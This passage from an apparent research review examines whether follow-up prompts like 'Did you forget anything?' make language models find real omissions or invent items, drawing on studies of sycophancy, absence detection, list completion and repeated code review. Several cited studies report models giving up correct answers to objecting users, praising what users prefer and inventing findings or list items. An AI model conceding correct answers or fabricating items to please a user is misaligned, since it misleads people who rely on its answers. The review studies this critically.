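| Wrong answer, no challenge | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Wrong answer with a challenge | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

The model mostly followed whatever answer the message contained. Telling the model it was wrong added little when the message also suggested the correct answer, and did nearly six times as much harm as good when the message suggested no answer. "Did you forget anything?" also suggests no answer, but it is milder than the bare challenge because it doesn't claim an error. It is also less restrictive than the request to answer again, which included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong.

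Errors that remained after one request to answer again were hard to correct. Qwen2.5-7B's answers contained 81 of them. Further requests up to the fifth turn corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Tran then gave four models a sentence from a reference document. The best-ranked sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of such errors, and the best-ranked sentence without it corrected 2% to 12%.

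This suggests that, in a follow-up prompt, having the lease in the context matters more than the question. The models in this experiment had 3 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they gave single answers rather than lists.

### Corrections and concessions

A model that changes its answer may be correcting an error or conceding to the user, and a count of changes does not distinguish the two. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, set out to separate them in eleven frontier models. They replayed short conversations in which a user disputes the model's answer, and compared each with a control copy that left out the objection. The effect of the objection is the difference in how often the model changed its answer. The control is needed because models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks for it again. Even without an objection,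 Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 26% of the time on the longest arithmetic problems.

Those problems asked the model to update two counters over many rounds and say whether one ended above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% in the control to between 70% and 91% under four of the six civil objections. At least 84.6% of those reworked replies reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing a calculation. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, 98% of its replies without visible working switched, and it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

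In a listing task, Sonnet's behaviour would correspond to rereading the lease and adding a clause it had missed, and Haiku's to adding a clause because the user seemed to expect one, so both lists would grow by one item. Huang and Zhang did not test lists, but their experiment shows that the same question can lead one model to actually check its answer and another to acquiesce.

They also found that the type of objection matters. On moral questions, how much a model gave way to a user who stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to how much it gave way to one who only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 when the user made a hedged dispute. Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. "Did you forget anything?" names no alternative, so it resembles a dispute. Many sycophancy scores come from tests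 in which the user states an opinion, so they may be poor predictors of how a model handles a follow-up prompt.

Huang and Zhang first asked each model the same moral question 21 times to see how consistently it answered. The effect of an objection was nearly 40 points larger on questions where the answers were split than on those where all 21 agreed. A list of a tenant's obligations has borderline cases too, such as a clause saying that the tenant "should" air the rooms. If the same pattern holds, a follow-up prompt would change the model's decision about that clause more often than its decision about the rent. The model would then have added the item by applying a looser definition of an obligation, not by recalling something it had forgotten or inventing something new.

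### Tag questions and the user's tone

A user can also build the expected answer into the question, as in "You missed something, right?" According to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, which Parikh cites, a tag like "right?" implies that the speaker already holds the view and wants confirmation. A model that treated questions as evidence would take this into account and give more weight to a user who sounded sure than to one who sounded doubtful, at least if users' confidence tended to track the truth.

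Parikh tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Parikh either asked a plain question, such as "Is Luna the better choice?", or stated "Luna is the better choice" and added "right?" or "maybe?". The models had to answer yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options in each decision to cancel out any preference a model had for one of them. Agreement averaged 48% for the plain question, 41% with "right?" and 68% with "maybe?". The tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than the confident "right?" in 103 of the 106 models.

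Part of this gap may come from the meaning of the sentence, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as asking only whether Luna might be better. Asking whether the user should go with Luna leaves less room for that reading, and with that question the gap shrank from 27.3 to 20.6 points.

Newer models were also more resistant to the tag "right?". In the GPT family, its effect on agreement went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and in the Claude family from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Sonnet 5.5. But the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the neutral wording used for comparison. The average effect across models was −7.1 points with the first neutral wording, −1.4 with one that named both options and −17 with one that asked whether to go with one of them. The models did not show the same resistance to a stated preference. When the user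 wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the plain question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

Both versions reveal the same preference, so a model that responded to that information would have treated them much the same. The models seem to react to the form of the request instead. Cat names are a matter of taste, unlike the contents of a lease, so the figures do not apply to follow-up prompts. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a model adds items because it has correctly inferred the user's suspicion. It also gives some reason to test tentative wordings such as "Maybe you missed something?" as well as forceful ones.

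### Whether newer models still give way

Much of the evidence on challenges comes from models that are no longer in wide use. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It counted a finding as expired if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. By that standard, 44% had expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged, which FlipFlop measured.

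The retest also covered invented references. In a 2023 study, 55% of the citations ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. This suggests that these two models may also fabricate less when asked follow-up questions, but the retest did not check this, because its prompts asked for a literature review once and did not press for more sources afterwards.

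The study supports a narrower claim than the headline of Губайловский's report, which was about growing flattery. Six of the study's eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, and the one on sycophancy that had grown stronger was that models' praise follows the user's preference. Praising a poem because the user likes it is a different failure from giving up a correct answer.

Expiry also describes a trend across models under the original test conditions, so an effect can remain strong in particular models or under more pressure. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026), a second model played a mistaken user who objected for up to 25 turns, adapting its arguments to the replies. All seven models tested, including four production systems, gave way more often as the conversation went on. In models with readable reasoning, the correct position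 often remained in the reasoning even when the model conceded in its reply, so a lack of knowledge does not explain those concessions.

Together, the two studies suggest that a current model is likely to withstand one short challenge but less likely to withstand many. Asking "Did you forget anything?" once is more like the short challenge. Asking five times is closer to the long conversation, though repeating a polite question puts much less pressure on the model than a determined opponent who also uses emotional appeals, the tactic most associated with concessions in that experiment.

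### The objection that models lean towards "no"

People tend to say "yes" too often in surveys, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports that language models lean towards "no". In the paper, Daniel Braun tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o on nine tasks using legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question came in five versions. The neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was "valid" or "void". The other four asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, whether the model *didn't* agree, and whether the model disagreed.

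In English, replacing the neutral question with a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Asking "Do you agree?" had a similar effect. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. In German, the plain yes/no question raised the number of "no" answers by 220% for Mistral but lowered it by 24% for GPT-4o. Braun concluded that the English results reflect a preference for the word "no", because "no" answers also appeared to increase for four of the five models when the question was "Do you disagree?".

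That last comparison has a flaw. On a "disagree" question, "no" means that the clause is valid, but the study compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. A better check puts the "agree" and "disagree" questions side by side. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of them for each clause, so its two rates of "yes" add up to 100%. A preference for "no" would make the sum smaller. The study's English counts give these rates:

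| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this check, four of the five models answered "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was close to consistent. This is not firm evidence of acquiescence either, because the prompts always listed "Yes" before "No", each version had only one wording, and a model may misread "disagree". "Valid" answers did drop on the plain yes/no question, but the neutral question always listed "valid" first, which may have inflated the starting figure.

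Earlier results were also unclear. In 2023 Tjuatja and colleagues rewrote 176 opinion questions in the form "Wouldn't you agree that...?" and gave them to nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2. Some models moved towards the suggested answer and some moved away from it. Braun argued that the negative wording was ambiguous, because both "yes" and "no" can express agreement.

A simple yes/no test is hard to interpret because a model may favour a particular word, a position in the list of options or a verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the question, the order of the options and the labels separately, in 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred the word "no" and the option listed last, but had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no preference between the words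 but favoured the affirmative verdict, even when letters or other labels replaced "yes" and "no". This bias would not show up in a test that only reversed the question.

A model can also lean towards answering "no" and still give in to its users, so a lean towards "no" on a questionnaire does not show that it resists them. When Huang and Zhang's simulated user stated the opposite answer to an arithmetic problem fairly confidently, the models' yes/no answers shifted towards "no" by 13.5 points on average. Under the same pressure, Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers.

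Braun's results are even weaker evidence about how models respond to a request for more items. A chatbot asked "Did you forget anything?" can start listing obligations without first answering yes or no. Braun only asked models to classify text they were given. The models had no opportunity to invent anything, so the results cannot show how often a follow-up prompt leads to a fabricated item.

The bias could matter in software that forces a one-word answer before asking for more, as GraphRAG does. A model biased toward answering "no" would tend to stop if the check were "Did you miss anything?" and to continue if it were "Is the list complete?". The wording could then change the final count even if the model had read the document equally well both times.

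## Why models cannot easily tell that a list is complete

"Did you forget anything?" would be hard to answer even for a model free of sycophancy. The model can show that a list is incomplete by finding one obligation it lacks, but to confirm that nothing is missing, it has to check the whole lease against the list without making a mistake.

Small error rates add up over so many comparisons. Suppose a lease contains 40 obligations, all 40 are on the list, and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one is missing. If the errors are independent, the model has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of checking all 40 without a mistake. More often than not, it would wrongly conclude that the complete list is missing an obligation.

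### Searching for a gap

Models also seem to be worse at noticing what is absent than what is present. One proposed reason is the way they process text. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which relates the parts of a text to each other through a calculation called attention. For every token in the context, the model computes a key, a row of numbers that works like a label. For the token it is currently processing, it also computes a query, which works like a search term. The share of attention that token *i* gives to token *j* is

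*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *d* the number of values in each. The sum runs over all the tokens *m* that the model can see at that point. The better a key matches the query, the larger its share.

A search for the duty to clear the gutters can match that duty's tokens if the list includes it, but an omission has no tokens and therefore no key. Attention shares always add up to 1, so when the search fails, the attention still goes to whatever fits best, perhaps the duty to clean the windows. A model combines many such calculations and can still work out that something is missing, but this plausibly takes more steps than finding something that is there.

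*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to name exactly what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The prompts averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have solved every task by comparing the two versions.

The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines recall *R* and precision *P* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a model could not do well by copying out the whole document. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on had the best average score, 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. Number sequences were fairly easy for the best models, but no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

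Three of the models also did the reverse task, in which the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. The models found nearly all of the insertions in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on the code. But such lines are out of place in a poem or a program, which may also have made them easy to find.

To test the attention explanation, Fu and colleagues put a visible "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. All three models improved:

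| Model | Average F1 without marker | Average F1 with marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The result fits the explanation, but the marker also shows the model where to look and how many lines to supply. A user who suspects an omission can't add a marker because they don't know where the gap is.

Models scored lower when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for follow-up prompts, because a list should be nearly complete after one or two of them. Fu and colleagues suggest that long gaps are easier because the model can keep copying until it reaches a line that is still there. The scoring may also contribute. If only one line is missing, a model that finds it and wrongly names one other has a precision of 50%.

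These models date from early 2025 or before. AbsenceBench's project page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, also covers 14 models and gives the same top scores, so it adds no evidence about newer ones. In the two models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% and took about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the length of the average prompt. The benchmark also does not test whether models can recognise a complete document, because the researchers had deleted something from the documents.

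### Omissions in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) did include complete documents. Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, and developers often have a second model judge the result. The study tested such judges on 495 pairs of notes. Each pair had a complete note and a copy with a single error. In 293 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it had something added or altered.

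The test measured how often each of eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note below its twin, counting ties as half, so chance would be 50%. The judges scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. In half the versions, the judge was asked only whether the note was accurate, which is not a fair test of omissions. But the versions that also asked about completeness did little better, at 54% to 63%.

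In practice, a judge sees one note without its counterpart. When asked whether a note was accurate and complete, yes or no, the model failed 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the notes with nothing wrong. Judging a note with nothing wrong is fairly close to answering "Did you forget anything?" about a complete list, although some of the model's objections may have concerned accuracy, and it was reviewing another system's note rather than its own answer.

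The researchers suggest that an open question about what is missing gives the model no specific item to look for. If so, giving it specific items should help. They had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check one by one whether each was in the note. This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and only 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same two steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both were improvements, but even the single prompt missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions.

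The weakness varies between models. A Gemini model was also much worse at detecting omissions than additions, yet one version flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. People may not share the weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

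### What counts as missing

Checking a note for omissions is also hard because people disagree about what belongs in it. In a companion study, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had a model search 565 notes from three commercial scribes for possible errors. The same model and one from another developer then reviewed 5,898 candidates under instructions to reject any that they could reasonably argue against, and a third model settled disagreements. Omissions survived much less often than errors that a reviewer could confirm by pointing to the text:

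| Type of error | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |
| All types, including others | 5,898 | 618 | 10.5% |

An audit of 40 rejected omissions found that the model had made up only one, a fact that never appeared in the consultation. The auditor, which was one of the two reviewing models in a second role, classed 26 of the others as unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note and 10 as recorded elsewhere in the note. It judged the remaining three to be wrongly rejected.

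The confirmed share also depended heavily on the instructions. On a sample of 1,295 candidates of all types, one reviewing model confirmed 9.3% under the strict instructions and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

Much the same could happen with the lease. A model asked whether it forgot anything can usually find a real detail it left out, such as the address for notices or the form in which the tenant must give them. The count would then rise because the model had applied a looser standard for what to list, as with the borderline clause about airing the rooms.

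### Knowing when to stop

A model writing a list has to decide after each item whether to stop and, if not, what to write next. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, express the probability of a list with items *e*₁ to *e*ₖ as

P(list) = P(stop | *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ) × ∏ᵢ P(*e*ᵢ | *e*₁, …, *e*ᵢ₋₁)

with every term also depending on the request. The formula has no step in which the model counts the items still to come. It has learned from other lists when stopping is likely, and a list of tenant's duties can look finished at seven items whether the lease contains seven or ten.

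Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by showing models 15 words and asking them to list all those with, for example, a double letter. They also asked about each word separately. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged single words and 0.48 when it wrote the list. With numbers and rules such as "is even", it judged every number correctly but scored only 0.79 on the lists. The model could apply the rule and had all the candidates in its prompt, so most of the loss came from producing the list in one go.

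Reasoning before answering cut this gap from 0.26 to 0.01 in GPT-5.1, presumably because a model that reasons can check 15 words one at a time. However, identifying an obligation in a lease is not as simple as looking for a double letter. Writing tests for computer programs also lacks such a simple rule, and on that task reasoning narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model but did not help GPT-5.1.

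Chen and colleagues also planted mistakes in answer keys and asked models to review them. The models detected extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Some of those detections were luck, since the models also reported errors in correct keys. With the false alarms subtracted, detection was 0.30 for extra items and 0.09 for missing ones, and the second figure was too small to distinguish from zero.

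### After the true items run out

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested older models on 95 questions with short lists of answers, asking for 25 items each time. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. The models typically gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeated what they had already written. Larger models repeated themselves less and invented more, so their mistakes were harder to spot.

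The researchers also asked for lists about people who did not exist, such as the works of a made-up manga artist. The Pythia models never declined. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output of the smallest models and more than 30% of the output of larger ones.

Asking for 25 items is closer to the forced fabrication experiments than to a polite follow-up prompt, because it implies that the items exist. But even without the number, the average number of invented items per list rose from 2.9 in small Pythia models to 6.2 in large ones. Telling chat-trained models to list only facts they were sure of, and to stop when they could recall no more, made nearly all of them invent more. Some versions of Llama 3 were better at ending a list. All these models are now obsolete, and many had no training in conversation, so they had never learned to decline.

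Later models are better at recognising invented subjects. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.2, short questions about made-up artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the subject was made up. They had more trouble with the obscure subjects, perhaps because training had left some trace of these and a guess might be right. If so, follow-up prompts are riskiest on topics the model has only partly learned, such as the usual lease terms in a small country. However, the researchers asked for single answers and did not press for more.

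Models also repeated items from long lists. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) gave models a shuffled set with one member removed and asked for the missing item. For the numbers 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4, the answer is 2. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did fairly well with fewer than 128 numbers. Beyond 256, they increasingly named a number that was already in the prompt. They also recommended films that the user had listed as already seen.

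The task became easier when the question named a candidate. Llama 3 8B classified a given number as on or off the list with about 75% accuracy for lists of up to 1,024 numbers, against 50% for guessing. Sileo's prompt asked for one item and no explanation, which ruled out the step-by-step checking that newer reasoning models can do. Even in 2024 the problem began at around 100 items, so it would not explain a wrong addition to a list of seven obligations, but it is more relevant to an audit of several hundred files.

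### The trade-off between coverage and accuracy

A branch of learning theory called language generation in the limit studies a similar conflict in the abstract. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings. A learner sees more and more examples from an unknown language and has to produce new members of it. Ideally, it would eventually cover the whole language (a property theorists call breadth) without ever producing a string outside it.

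Suppose a learner sees examples from a set that is either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. If it has not seen 7,000,001 after a million examples, that number may be excluded or may just not have come up. A learner that assumes every unseen number belongs will be wrong if one is excluded. If it instead always leaves out the smallest number it hasn't seen, it will eventually settle on the right set when a number is excluded, but it will always be wrong when none is. More examples do not help, because there are always more unseen numbers.

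Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most collections of possible languages, no learner in a broad class can both achieve full breadth and stop making errors. This class includes models that predict the next token. Without the requirement of full breadth, if the possible languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner can always reach a point after which everything it produces is correct.

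Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe a result that for any such numbered collection, a learner can cover half the language while making only a finite number of errors. No learner can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat its examples, which can make up the other half. Panigrahi and colleagues also constructed larger collections in which coverage cannot exceed a fixed level however many errors the learner makes, so tolerating more invented items does not always produce more true ones.

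These theorems suggest why pressing a model for a complete list might lead it to invent items, but they do not prove that this happens with a lease. The theory assumes infinite languages, because a learner would eventually see every member of a finite one and have nothing new to produce. A lease has a limited number of obligations, and the model can check any candidate against the text. The impossibility result also assumes that the learner sees only correct examples. If it also sees strings labelled as wrong, it can achieve full breadth with only finitely many errors for any countable collection of languages. Training can supply such labels when raters mark down invented items. The theory best fits a follow-up prompt when there is no document and the model must generalise from the leases in its training data. Even then, it gives no estimate of how often the model will invent items.

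### Invented items that stay in the conversation

Fan and colleagues measured how often errors return once they enter a conversation. In their main test, each conversation opened with a prepared question, and a second model playing the user then asked two follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite sources for their claims. The share of unsupported claims tended to rise over the conversation in law, medicine and research, but it fell in coding, where the follow-up questions became narrower.

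For research questions, the share of incorrect references from the first answer that appeared again later ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2. Across all seven models, it was 137 of 1,860, or about 7%. GPT-5.2 gave fewer incorrect references in its first answers than most of the other models (166, against 433 for DeepSeek Reasoner) but repeated a larger share of them.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own earlier mistakes. The repeated references are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the researchers did not check whether the same references would also appear in a new conversation. A model might produce the same wrong title twice because of something in its parameters. However, the follow-up questions asked something new, and often did not call for the same source again. A request for an updated version of the same list does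 call for the earlier items, so the share of repeated references could be much higher in that case.

An invented duty stays on the list until someone removes it, even if the model never repeats it. Asking "Did you forget anything?" is unlikely to get it removed, because the question directs the model to duties in the lease that are missing from the list. Removing an invented duty requires checking each item on the list against the lease. That should be easier for a model than finding omissions, since it has a specific item to look up.

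## Repeated review in audits of documents and code

A user who does not know how many duties a lease contains cannot tell whether a longer list is better. Researchers who study automated review avoid this problem by planting errors in a text, so they know what there is to find and can count the true and false findings that each further review adds. The task differs slightly from the lease example because the model lists faults instead of contents. In most of these studies, the later review also takes place in a new conversation, without a follow-up prompt.

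### One review against two

The most detailed figures come from *More Rounds, More Noise*, in which Song Tae-Eun had Claude Opus 4.6 review ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors. One error made a function count Saturdays as business days, according to *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which reports an earlier experiment with the same texts.

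Song compared a single review with three kinds of second review, all in new sessions. One second reviewer saw the text and the questions that the first reviewer had for the author. Another also saw answers to those questions, written by a further session playing the author. A third saw only the text, exactly as a first reviewer would. The figures are averages per text, and the rows for two reviews combine both lists:

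| | Findings | True | False | Duplicates | Precision | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 30% | 53% |
| Second reviewer saw questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 20% | 59% |
| Second reviewer saw questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 20% | 61% |
| Second reviewer saw only the text | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 17% | 62% |

A duplicate is a finding about a planted error that another finding has already identified, and it counts against precision. Subtracting the single review from each combined list gives a rough picture of what the second review contributed:

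| | Findings | New true | False | Duplicates | False per new true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| Second, with questions | 6.1 | 0.32 | 3.94 | 1.84 | 12.3 |
| Second, with questions and answers | 5.9 | 0.39 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 8.3 |
| Second, with only the text | 9.1 | 0.46 | 4.47 | 4.17 | 9.7 |

Only 5% to 7% of the findings added by a second review were therefore true. The paper's text gives four to five false findings for each new true one in one place and about nine in another, while its table gives 8 to 12. The lower rate is close to the number of false findings added per reviewed text, so the two may have been confused.

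### Pressure to find something

The paper argues that pressure causes the false findings, because a reviewer who has to look again after the easy errors have been found invents new ones. In one case that fits this explanation well, the first review of a piece of code found three planted errors. The second reported seven new findings, one of them genuine. The others included style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

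The averages fit the acquiescence explanation less well. Precision was lowest when the second reviewer saw only the text. That reviewer had no earlier list to extend and could not know that a first review had taken place, so acquiescence to a follow-up cannot explain the result. It reported an average of 9.1 findings, nearly as many as a first reviewer. About 49% of them were false, compared with 56% in a first review.

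The second review was thus no noisier than the first, but most of its true findings were repeats. Merging two noisy lists is enough to produce this pattern, since both reviewers were looking for the same five planted errors. The scoring made the overlap look worse because it apparently counted a false finding twice when both reviewers made it, whereas someone merging the lists by hand would remove the duplicate.

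Pressure does not seem to have been the main cause. Its effect should have been clearest in the reviewer that saw the questions and answers, because the prompt told it to focus on new errors. But this reviewer added the fewest false findings, and they made up about the same share of its output (55%) as in a first review. The share was 65% for the reviewer that saw only the questions, so pressure may have played some part there. Any request to review a text may also prompt findings, but it would do so in both rounds. The comparison is not exact, because Song ran the text-only version once and the others three times.

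Some of the "false" findings may also have been real. A model wrote the 30 texts, which could contain errors that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later study of the same texts, confirms that a correct finding about such an error counts as a false positive. If one in five of the false findings from the text-only second review were real and new, that review would have added about 1.4 true findings and 3.6 false ones per text, or 2.6 false findings for each true one instead of 9.7.

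Song checked 20 borderline findings by hand for *More Rounds, More Noise* and judged all of them false. Software matched the other findings to planted errors by comparing line numbers and keywords. The study used one model and one set of texts, so its exact rates are unlikely to carry over to other audits.

Dong (2026) had a similar problem with supposedly clean material in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. In studies of scientific results and data, some of an auditor's flags on clean items pointed to real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while building the items. Dong also examined 20 flagged programs that had passed all their tests. Two behaved differently from the reference solution on inputs taken from the findings, and nine behaved the same on every such input. The findings about the other nine contained no input that Dong could test.

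### A second request in the same conversation

*Cross-Context Review* contains the closest test of a follow-up prompt. The model wrote a text and then reviewed it in the same conversation. The next message, translated from Korean, contained thanks, a note that "something may have been missed", and a request for another check from the beginning, with a focus on parts the model had not mentioned before.

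The second review had a precision of 21.0%, compared with 26.2% for a single review. It produced 5.5 findings per text, of which 1.1 were true, while a single review produced 5.6, of which 1.4 were true. These figures seem to cover only the second review's findings, since combining them with the first review's should not reduce the number of true findings. If so, marginal precision was at most about 21%, because some of the true findings may have repeated the first review.

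The evidence for these numbers is weak. Song tested the difference in only one run, and it was small enough to be due to chance. The surviving records are transcriptions without the model's raw output. Song excluded one of the three runs of single reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. According to Song's later study, nobody recorded the prompts actually sent in these sessions, so the wording above is only what the experiment specified.

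The experiment gives some support for moving a second review to a new conversation. Reviews in new conversations had a precision of 31.5% and a recall rate of 27.1%, compared with 21.0% and 22.7% for second reviews in the original conversation. But the model wrote mostly in English in the new conversations and in Korean in the original ones, which may have affected both the reviews and the scoring. Reviews in new conversations were also not clearly better than a single review in the original conversation.

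### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A prompt can encourage a model to report faults without requesting a second review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired each of more than 700 programming tasks with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement. They asked only for a yes or no in one prompt, and also for an explanation in another. In the longest prompt, they asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

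On MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, the models rejected this share of the correct programs:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

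Every model rejected correct code more often with the longest prompt than with the shortest on all three sets of tasks. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects, and Mistral rejected correct code less often with that prompt on all three sets. These models are well behind current ones.

The effect of the longest prompt looks like acquiescence. Like "Did you forget anything?", the prompt asks for material that exists only if something is wrong. A model reads the whole prompt before it gives a verdict, so the request for a fix can affect the verdict even though the fix comes later.

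However, the prompts also made some models better at catching bugs. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts and propose fixes on MBPP, the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to nearly zero, while the number of correct ones it rejected rose from 184 to 451. The model had become stricter with all the code, rejecting about 14 more correct programs for each additional buggy one it caught.

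Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given in 4,190 wrongful rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims of faulty logic, often without an example. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain.

Running the code removed many of these errors. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, software ran both versions on a set of tests. It overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or made things worse. This reduced GPT-4o's rate of wrongful rejections on MBPP from 88.7% to 40.0%, while raising its acceptance of buggy programs from zero to 0.4%. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which amount to an answer key that an ordinary code review may lack. A lease can't be run, so there is no equivalent check for it.

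Dong found a similar trade-off when one added sentence told an auditor to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover. In a sample of 56 defective programs, the number flagged rose from 10 to 25. In a larger comparison, the share of defective programs flagged rose by 30.9 percentage points, and the share of correct programs flagged rose by 20.7. A follow-up prompt that hints at an omission could plausibly have the same effect, since it also suggests that there is more to find.

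### What repeated runs recover

The case for asking again depends on how much a single pass misses. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease without access to the guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, then split each answer into claims and checked them against retrieved passages. The researchers repeated this three times with each of four retrieval methods, and a physician confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations among the flagged claims.

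A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 hallucinations, depending on the retrieval method. Three runs combined caught between 71% and 80%, so a user who stopped after one run would have missed about half of these. Only about 12% of the hallucinations caught with a given method turned up in all three runs.

The percentages probably overstate the system's performance, because the 59 errors include only those it flagged at least once. To estimate how many errors it never flagged, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the model's verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting, this suggests that about 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

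The three runs also appear to have checked separately written answers rather than the same text, although the four retrieval methods shared one answer within each run. A run could therefore miss a hallucination because its answer did not contain it. Some of the gain from combining runs would then reflect differences between the answers, not a better search of one answer.

Repeating the check also produced false alarms. Only 284 of the 606 flags (47%) were for true hallucinations. The flags covered 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were hallucinations. Agreement between checks helped somewhat to separate hallucinations from false alarms. Of the claims flagged with all four retrieval methods, 56% were hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged with only one. Keeping only claims flagged with at least three methods would have raised precision to 51% but lost 21 of the 59 hallucinations.

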